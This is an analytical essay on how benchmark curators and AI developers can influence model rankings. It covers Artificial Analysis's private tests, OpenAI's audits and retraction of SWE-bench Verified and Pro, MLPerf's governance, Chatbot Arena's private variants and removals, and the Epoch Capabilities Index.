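Artificial Analysis has used its discretion most consistently to increase the weight of private tests. The weights for v4.1 imply a private share of 18%, made up of AA-Omniscience and CritPt. The company reported a share of 40% for v4.2 and described this as double the earlier figure, though it is slightly more than double. The share then rose to 45% with v4.3 and 60% with v5.0.

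AA-Briefcase accounted for 15 of the 22 points added in v4.2, and the other seven came from giving more weight to the two private tests already in the suite. AutomationBench-AA then added five points, and FrontierCode added the last 15. The company wrote that the larger share would make it harder for AI labs to game the index, though it named no lab that had done so.

Keeping tasks private guards against contamination, but not against training on the test task. Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks for AA-Briefcase and sample questions for AA-Omniscience, and Zapier publishes part of AutomationBench. A developer can learn the format from these and write thousands of new tasks in the same style to train on.

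The private questions are also not fully hidden from model developers. A closed model normally runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud partner, so Artificial Analysis has to send its questions there to test the model. It keeps the correct answers to itself, but a developer could still benefit by saving the questions and paying experts to answer them. The announcements contain no evidence that any developer has done this.

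A larger private share also requires users to trust the curator more. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October, it corrected ambiguous and erroneous questions. Outsiders can find such errors in a public test and work out which models they affected, but they depend on the curator to do this for a private test.

### Who makes the tests and who pays the company

Artificial Analysis itself made tests worth 30% of the current index. Another 25% comes from three companies: Zapier, which sells software for automating office work; Surge AI, which supplies data for training AI models; and Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Research groups and open-source contributors made tests worth 35%. The remaining 10% is HLE-Diamond, a joint project of Scale AI, another supplier of training data, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

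Each of these companies gains publicity from a place in the suite, and a supplier of training data could also benefit if developers buy data to improve their scores on its test. These interests are reasons to disclose the connections, but they are not evidence that any of the companies influenced the selection.

GDPval shows why a developer's connection to a test is weak evidence by itself that the test favors its models. OpenAI created the dataset, and Artificial Analysis built GDPval-AA from it and graded the results. In June 2026, when GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1531, well below two models from a rival, Claude Fable 5 at 1818 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 1638.

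The company also sells services to the developers it ranks. In a report on the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) invited readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises" as subscribers, from $3,000 a quarter. It offered market research, strategy advice and benchmarking support. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* discloses that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

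Some developers are also partners of Artificial Analysis. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate cyber defence index with four partners, including IBM and NVIDIA, using tests that partners had contributed. In November, it worked with Google DeepMind to launch a test of work with complex visual files. Neither arrangement concerns the Intelligence Index, but NVIDIA and Google both have models ranked in that index.

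Li and colleagues could study S&P because credit ratings are public, whereas subscriptions to a research service are usually confidential. Nobody outside Artificial Analysis can run a similar study unless the company discloses which developers pay it, what they pay for and when they started paying.

### Whether developers prepared or asked for changes

The company's five announcements from June to October 2026 do not mention any developer asking for a test to be added, removed or reweighted, or training for a test because it was about to be added. This is only weak evidence that neither happened, because a curator has little reason to publish private requests and developers rarely explain how they chose their training data.

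Developers could plausibly prepare for a new test because they know how to raise scores. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that the way to do it is much clearer than the way to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If he is right, developers can respond to a new test more easily than curators can devise the next one.

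Kimi K3.1 Pro's October scores are consistent with its developer having prepared for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which joined the index in September, before the model was ranked. The model scored 67% on that test, the highest of any model, but 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses the same kind of command-line environment and had only just joined. GPT-6 Astra scored similarly on the two tests, with 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September and 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science in October.

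But Kimi also did much worse than Astra on HLE-Diamond and CritPt, so a general weakness in science could explain the difference. Moonshot AI might also have concentrated on software work because its customers wanted it, or trained for Terminal-Bench because the test was well known, whether or not it was part of this index. A single set of scores can't separate these explanations.

### A before-and-after test for preparation

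A better test would follow each developer's models over time on two benchmarks of the same skill, only one of which joins the index. If A is the score on the added benchmark and B the score on the other, the excess gain from an earlier model (1) to a later one (2) is:

excess gain = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

The table gives an invented example in which the curator adds the first benchmark between the summer and autumn models.

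| Benchmark | Spring model | Summer model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the index in late summer | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Similar, never added | 33 | 42 | 54 |

From spring to summer, the excess gain is 10 − 9, or one point. From summer to autumn, it is 20 − 12, or eight points. The first comparison matters because the added benchmark may have been improving faster all along. Here it was improving only one point faster, so the seven-point increase would suggest that the developer put extra effort into the benchmark after it was added. If the same thing happened across many developers and several additions, but not with benchmarks that the company considered and left out, the evidence for extra effort would be fairly strong.

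Artificial Analysis already runs many of the tests that such a study would need. It could compare AutomationBench-AA, which joined the index in September, with EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, a test of business workflows that it runs separately. APEX-Agents-AA, a test of professional work, is a possible counterpart for AA-Briefcase.

Removals from the index allow a second comparison, much as the 2002 rule on foreign companies did for the S&P 500. Artificial Analysis still runs GDPval-AA, so a researcher could check whether developers' progress on it slows after October 2026 relative to the tests that stayed. IFBench would be less useful because progress on a saturated test slows anyway.

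The study could also separate memorisation from practice. The company adjusted the public sample of AA-Omniscience so that models perform about equally well on it and on the private questions. If a later model does much better on the public sample than on the private questions, memorisation is a likely cause. If it improves equally on both but not on similar tests, practice at that type of question is more likely.

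The comparison could still mislead the researcher, because curators tend to add tests that are becoming popular, and developers may train for a popular test whether or not it is in the index. The two benchmarks should start with similar scores, so that neither has more room for improvement. Both should use the same AI judge and effort settings throughout, because changing either can shift scores considerably. With only 66 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to six points, so an excess gain of five points for a single developer would be weak evidence.

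To detect early preparation, the researcher would also need scores from models that developers finished before the new test became public, not just before it was added to the index. Open-weights models are easy to test later, but a developer can withdraw an old closed model at any time. Artificial Analysis could solve this problem by running candidate tests privately for several months before deciding which to admit, then publishing the scores for all of them. The September revisions would still be difficult to study separately, because they were announced three days apart. If a model took months to train, the researcher couldn't tell which announcement its developer was responding to.

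## Developers who help choose the tests: SWE-bench Verified and MLPerf

AI developers sometimes help choose the tests used to evaluate their models, whereas companies that wanted to influence the S&P 500 committee could at most buy ratings from another division of the committee's parent company. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, then reported its own models' scores on it and later urged other developers to stop using it.

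### How OpenAI selected the tasks

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. The model gets the report or request, along with the code from before it was resolved, and has to write its own solution. Hidden tests then check that the solution works and hasn't broken anything else.

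Some of these tests required details missing from the report. In one task, the hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could act on their own, which it treats as a safety question, so it had reason to worry about a benchmark that understated their ability.

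OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the benchmark's original authors had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and it was dropped if any of them reported a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. To get the final 500, OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and chose the rest at random.

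GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with the screening having removed impossible ones. OpenAI had little room to favour its own model at the final stage, because it included most of the tasks that passed the screening. It also published the ratings and the rating instructions. However, it gave new scores only for GPT-4o, so the announcement doesn't show whether the selection changed how competing models ranked.

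### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks.

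OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that correct solutions could fail because they were written differently. Another 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the task description.

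The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, no model could honestly score above 83.6%, and the top scores were already close to that.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes.

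OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. The company didn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so the experiment can't show whether contamination helped one developer more than another.

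Auditing only the tasks that one model failed can favor that model, even if the audit is accurate. Suppose models A and B each solve 400 of 500 tasks and fail on different ones, and half of each model's failures are due to tests that are too strict. Such a test rejects some correct solutions and accepts others, so one model can pass where the other fails. An audit of A's failures finds 50 faulty tasks, all of which B passed. Removing them raises A's score from 80% to 88.9% and lowers B's from 80% to 77.8%. Auditing B's failures instead would have the opposite effect. OpenAI avoided this problem by dropping the whole benchmark instead of removing the faulty tasks.

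### Where OpenAI stood on the old test and the new one

OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. Scale AI built this benchmark from longer and more varied tasks, 731 of which are public. When Pro came out, most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score on Pro was 23.3%, according to Scale Labs.

The table compares OpenAI's position on the two benchmarks. The figures for SWE-bench Verified come from 15 leading entries on its public leaderboard that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Each entry combines a model with software that helps it work through the task, so the scores don't measure the models alone.

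| Benchmark and date | Best OpenAI model | Best rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, early 2026 | None named among the 15 entries | Claude 4.5 Opus, 79.2% |
| Pro, at launch | GPT-5, 23.3% | Claude Opus 4.1, 23.1% |
| Pro, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 56.8% | Lower, according to OpenAI |
| Pro, 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 64.6% | Claude Mythos 5, 80.3% |

Four of the 15 entries on SWE-bench Verified don't name a model, so some of those may have used an OpenAI model. Still, Claude models held the top two places.

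OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* claimed a "new industry high" on SWE-bench Pro 18 days before the company recommended that others use the benchmark. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the company believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding. The new model scored only 0.4 points higher than OpenAI's previous coding model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex*, a difference of about three tasks.

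By July, Anthropic's models were far ahead on Pro. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The next day it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% to Claude Fable 5's 80% in OpenAI's own results (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Willison (*GPT-5.6*, 2026) suggested that this gap might help explain the timing of OpenAI's criticism.

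### The case for the retraction

The faults in SWE-bench Pro were real, whatever OpenAI's motive. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more.

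Some broken tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have earned at least ten of those points on broken tasks. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution.

OpenAI's announcement didn't include scores on the sound tasks alone, which would show whether Anthropic's lead depended on the broken ones. Those scores can't be calculated from the totals. With 30% of tasks broken, Claude Fable 5 could have solved anywhere from 71% to 100% of the sound tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 49% to 92%.

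People without OpenAI's commercial interest in the result had found the same problems. The day after the February recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks and begged developers not to switch. Many tests barely checked the intended feature, and one required the model to reproduce a bug. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had also dropped Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's retraction, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

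The February recommendation is harder to defend than the retraction. OpenAI had checked Pro for contamination and found less than in SWE-bench Verified, but it reported no check of Pro's hidden tests like the one it had just used to reject the older benchmark. One outsider found serious faults in those tests within a day. OpenAI may have been careless, but a company also has less reason to look for faults in a benchmark it leads.

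Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark but still provides results on 484 of its tasks. Scale now has a second version of SWE-bench Pro. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on it, so the new version is already saturated.

### Rankings after an automated audit

Outsiders can now check benchmarks cheaply. Wang and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent reads a task's instructions, tests and files and looks for faults. It rates faults as major if they make the task practically unsolvable and as minor if an expert could work around them. The checks cost an average of about $0.60 per task, or about $300 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

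The researchers applied the system to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7%. It flagged 4.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 11.6% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. These rates are well below OpenAI's, but the system found major faults almost three times as often in Pro, which OpenAI recommended, as in Verified, which OpenAI rejected.

For the leaderboard analysis, Wang and colleagues also let the auditor see records of models attempting the tasks, which generally helped it find more major faults. They then recalculated the SWE-bench Verified ranking, once without the tasks that had major faults and once without any of the flagged tasks. The top three entries kept their places both times, but others moved a lot.

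| Entry | Original rank | Without major faults | Without any flagged task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Warp | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15 | 14 | 7 |

Warp, a coding tool, rises seven places or falls four depending on whether minor faults count as grounds for removing a task. A company that controlled the benchmark could justify either rule as a way to remove bad tasks. But the changes in rank exaggerate the differences in performance, because only 0.8 percentage points separate fourth place from 15th when every flagged task is removed.

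The audit also makes mistakes. Reviewers fully agreed with 92% of the 25 major faults they checked from its report on SWE-bench Verified, but with only 73% of a sample from 12 benchmarks that the system had audited without records of attempts. The audit found only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently identified.

The auditor was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so one competitor's model helped decide which tasks should count towards the others' scores. There is no evidence that the audit favoured Anthropic, but repeating it with models from several developers would be a simple check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could raise their scores by selectively excluding flagged tasks. They therefore published the evidence for every finding and the results under more than one exclusion rule, instead of a single corrected leaderboard.

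### Telling maintenance from self-interest

An outsider can verify that a benchmark has faults but not why a developer announced them when it did. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with both self-interest and real concern about the faults. It recommended SWE-bench Pro when it claimed to lead on it and withdrew the recommendation when it was far behind. But it also disclosed contamination in its own models, and it published its poor score on Pro a day after withdrawing the recommendation, when it could have left the benchmark out.

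The dates of the audit would help show whether self-interest motivated it. That motive is less likely if OpenAI decided to examine Pro before it knew how GPT-5.6 and its rivals had scored, although the company could still have chosen when to publish the audit. Much of that choice would be removed by a public schedule of audits and a rule that a benchmark is retired once a fixed share of its tasks are found to be faulty.

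It would also help to know how closely OpenAI examines tests on which it does well. It claimed a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when it released GPT-5.6. The maintainers of the earlier Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed fixes to 22 of its 89 tasks, so this family of tests deserves the same scrutiny as SWE-bench Pro. If OpenAI audited both with equal effort and published the results regardless of the outcome, outsiders would have much better reason to trust its decisions.

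### MLPerf and its competing members

MLPerf is a group of benchmark suites that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its publisher, MLCommons, is an industry consortium whose members include NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Google. Members develop the tests and rules in working groups, so a chipmaker can help choose a task on which its own products will compete.

These companies have expertise that an outside curator might lack. Their engineers know which models customers run and whether a proposed test will work on different kinds of hardware. They also know which tests suit their own chips. For example, systems with a lot of memory or fast connections between chips have an advantage when the test uses a very large model. In 2025, MLCommons replaced GPT-3 with the larger Llama 3.1 405B in its training suite, which kept the suite closer to current practice but could also have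 affected some companies' products more than others.

Submitters run the tests on their own systems, so they need the task and its reference code before the deadline. MLPerf therefore can't keep them secret and relies on limits to what companies may change. In its "closed" division, everyone has to use an equivalent of the reference model, so nobody can gain speed by substituting an easier one. The rules forbid software that detects a benchmark and behaves differently. Submitters also share their code and can challenge one another's results before publication.

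Companies can still spend months making their software fast on the chosen models. This helps customers who use those models, but the results may overstate how fast the same system would run other models.

Rivalry within a working group offers some protection that OpenAI's decision on SWE-bench Pro lacked. If one chipmaker proposes a test that suits only its own products, the others have the knowledge and the motive to object. This works less well when members' interests coincide. For instance, they might all prefer a test that is cheap to run, even if buyers would learn more from an expensive one.

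### A model of influence over the weights

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this incentive mathematically. A firm can spend effort ℓ on influencing a benchmark's design, which changes the weight of an item according to:

new weight = original weight + λ × ℓ × a

Here λ measures how easily outsiders can influence the design, so influence effort has no effect when λ is zero, and a indicates whether the item favours the firm. The firm gains a reward that depends on its score, and pays for improving its model, training it on the benchmark and trying to influence the design. It should increase its influence effort until any more would cost more than it brings in. Under these assumptions, the firm puts more effort into influence when scores matter more or when the curator is easier to sway.

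Suppose a firm scores 80 on coding and 60 on science, its rival scores 60 and 80, and the suite weights the two tests equally. Both average 70. If the firm persuades the curator to give coding 60% of the weight, its average rises to 72 and its rival's falls to 68. The firm gains a four-point lead without changing its model, and persuading the curator is worthwhile if that lead is worth more to the firm than the money and effort it takes.

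In Esposito and Zhang's formula for a firm's score, the weights affect only how much random error the score contains, so a heavier weight on a favourable item doesn't systematically raise the score. The example depends on an assumption missing from their equations, that the total is a weighted average, as it is on most leaderboards. Their proof therefore doesn't fully establish the prediction, though it is plausible.

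The authors consider choosing test items a more realistic way to influence a benchmark than making small changes to its weights. OpenAI's recommendation and retraction of SWE-bench Pro are consistent with such influence, but also with an honest developer discovering the faults late. The model also covers only one firm's effort at a time. In a group like MLPerf's, rivals could push the weights in opposite directions and partly cancel out one another's influence.

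Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover over 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average about 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was some 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports Esposito and Zhang's view that people who can write very hard test questions are scarce, though micro1 has a commercial interest in that view. The paper includes no measurements of λ or of any firm's spending on influence.

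## Chatbot Arena's discretion over private testing and model removal

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators decide which models take part, how often each appears and what developers can find out before a release. Because visitors supply the tasks, the case bears only indirectly on changes to a benchmark suite. It matters because researchers have documented developers using the freedom that the operators gave them.

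Researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. They later renamed it LMArena, and it is now called Arena. Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

### How votes become ratings

The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that assigns each competitor a strength, β. The probability that model i beats model j is:

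P = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

The Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a more familiar scale:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time against each other, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the 20th, which corresponds to a lead of only 56 points. An error of a few points can therefore move a model several places.

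The ratings also depend on which models are compared. If every pair receives the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks models by average win rate, so adding a model can reverse the order of the others here too. Suppose model B beats model A in 52% of votes, and the operators add model C, which loses to A 70% of the time and to B 55% of the time. A now wins 59% of its votes on average and B wins 53.5%, so A moves ahead of B. This can happen because people's preferences don't fit a single scale of strength. If they did, adding C would change the order only by chance.

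### The 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, prompting the models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to academic labs.

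A model's description of itself is imperfect evidence of who developed it. Four of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on one or two replies, and some of the Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But the Arena did not dispute the count in its published reply, and it confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

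Meta's Llama 4 model Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena in early April 2025, which puzzled users who found it worse than some models ranked below it. One report suggests this may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one it released. Meta's private testing is well documented, but nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how the 27 privately tested variants scored, so it is unknown how much the testing contributed to Maverick's rank.

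### Why the best of several ratings is too high

Suppose a model's true rating is 1200 and each test comes out by chance at either 1190 or 1210, with equal probability. A single test gives 1200 on average. If the developer tests two identical copies and publishes only the better result, that result is 1210 unless both copies score 1190, so the average rises to 1205 even though the model is no better. With five copies, all five score 1190 only once in 32 attempts on average, and the average published rating is 1209.4.

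Singh and colleagues calculated that a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Their formula gives an upper bound of 17.7 points on the expected gain from choosing the best of 50 identical copies. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is about 14 points. LMArena estimated about 11 in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, so the two sides roughly agree on how much a developer can gain from luck alone.

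LMArena disagrees more with Singh and colleagues about variants that differ in quality. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 such variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary elsewhere in the paper inconsistently gives about 100 points for ten variants.) LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had picked that amount arbitrarily.

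Much of such a gain is also real. Suppose the true ratings of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of the paper's examples. The variant with the best score then scores about 47 points above the typical one on average, of which about 43 reflect a true difference and about 4 are luck. This supports LMArena's argument that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. However, "best" here means the model Arena voters prefer, which may not be the best for other uses. A developer that tests many variants also has an advantage over one that submits a single model.

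The researchers also tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Those intervals overlap too, so this result can't show how much of the gap was due to quality.

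### Unequal access to prompts

Each comparison sends a user's prompt to two models, so a developer whose models appear often sees more of what Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues used each developer's share of comparisons to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, and a group of 83 open-weight models 29.7% combined. OpenAI and Google each had a model that appeared in 34% of comparisons on its busiest day in the sample, while the highest figure for Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

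Past prompts can help a developer prepare because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of the training mixture. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with 70%.

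LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain in live voting. A model could also become better at answering ordinary requests without knowing more, so the flat MMLU score doesn't prove that the improvement was superficial. The experiment shows what developers could gain by training on Arena data, but the researchers had no direct evidence of which developers had done so.

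### Unannounced removals

The Arena's public code listed 47 models as removed. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models barely appeared in comparisons in March and April 2025, and described all 205 as "silently deprecated". At least 158 of these were not on the public list. The researchers counted 80% of proprietary models as removed, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of fully open-source ones.

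A removed model keeps a rating based on old prompts, and the mix of prompts changes over time. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was removed early would have had little chance to benefit. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers changed the final ranking by removing one model halfway through. They did not estimate how much removals had changed the Arena's actual ranking.

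Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, came closer to doing so with a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They recalculated the ranking with and without each family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude. Including a family could move other models by one to four places relative to one another. Deleting the same number of votes at random reproduced some, but not all, of this movement. An operator who decides which models stay can therefore affect the order of the rest, much as a suite's curator can by choosing which tests to keep.

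### The Arena's reply and its current rules

LMArena denied having a secret policy and pointed out that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules left this unclear. It also said that every developer had the same access, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. However, Cohere had submitted some of those models for the study, and equal access helps only the developers who know about it.

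The table compares the paper's five recommendations with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out the current rules.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants permanently | Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to the system's constraints |
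| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas; a newer version or cheaper and better rivals can justify removal |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
| List every removed model | A public list records all models retired from comparisons |

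Only the last recommendation has clearly become a rule, but the Arena has added other protections. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or suppress the score.

The Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. New votes reduce the part of the score that came from luck. If the Arena pools old and new votes, a lucky gain of 14 points from 3,000 private votes falls to about 7 after 3,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000 new votes. If it discards the private votes, the lucky gain disappears at once. Neither method removes the advantage of picking the variant that voters prefer. The rules don't specify which method the Arena uses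 or how many new votes are enough.

The curator of a benchmark suite would create the same opportunity if it ran several unreleased versions of a model on its private tests and let the developer choose which result to publish. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this, because the developer needs only the scores to choose.

### Submitting near-copies and other models

A developer could also get several chances at a high ranking by publicly releasing near-copies of a model. The evidence for this comes from theory and simulations, and Hays and colleagues don't report any developer using it to climb the ranking. In their simplest example, ten developers each have one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer submits five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

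For a more realistic estimate, Hays and colleagues took the Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. Some models rose by seven places or more when their developer added a single copy, but the very best models gained almost nothing. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard.

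The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires developers to rank their own models in advance. No model may then score higher than one that its developer ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies score 1210 and 1190 by chance. The developer's best score is 1210 if it happened to rank the lucky copy first, but otherwise both copies get 1190. On average, its best score is 1200, the same as with one copy. In the simulations, the remedy removed nearly all the benefit of copying.

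It works less well when developers can add models over time, as they can on the Arena. A developer could submit copies one after another, ranking each above the last, until one got a lucky score. Developers may also misjudge the order of their own models, or misreport it to protect one they want to promote. Hays and colleagues suggest letting developers use private testing to learn the correct order, provided the votes from those tests don't count towards the public ranking.

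A developer could even benefit from adding copies of someone else's model. If that model usually loses to the developer's model but beats the developer's rivals, each copy lowers the rivals' average win rate. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding ten copies of whichever existing model helped most. One model rose 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7.

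These figures probably overstate the danger on the live site. The simulation gave each copy the same results as the original, so any luck in those results counted again with every copy. Real copies would receive new votes. The main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so moving a model up or down there would take more copies. The Arena's current rules admit only "first-party" models, which should make it hard for a developer to enter copies of a rival's model.

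Fleisig and colleagues also tested a defence that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest jump from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81 places. As a simpler measure, they suggest stopping anyone from submitting many similar models at once.

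## The Epoch Capabilities Index, which keeps old tests and fits their difficulty

Chatbot Arena estimates a model's strength from the rivals it beats. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses benchmarks in place of rivals, so a model ranks high if it does well on tests where other models score poorly. Epoch AI doesn't set the weights by hand, unlike Artificial Analysis, and it can keep a test in the calculation after the leading models have saturated it.

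### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index. It gives each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two, a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve that the Arena uses, links them to the score one would expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

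A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
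|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model with a capability of 150, C − D is 4.6 on both benchmarks. Multiplying this by ARC-AGI's slope gives 0.97, which the formula converts to a score of 72%. WeirdML's smaller slope gives 0.37, which converts to 59%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model's capability must rise by about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

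Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It used to pick the values that minimised the squared errors. It now uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and favours those that predict the scores well. Each model gets an average estimate and a 90% interval.

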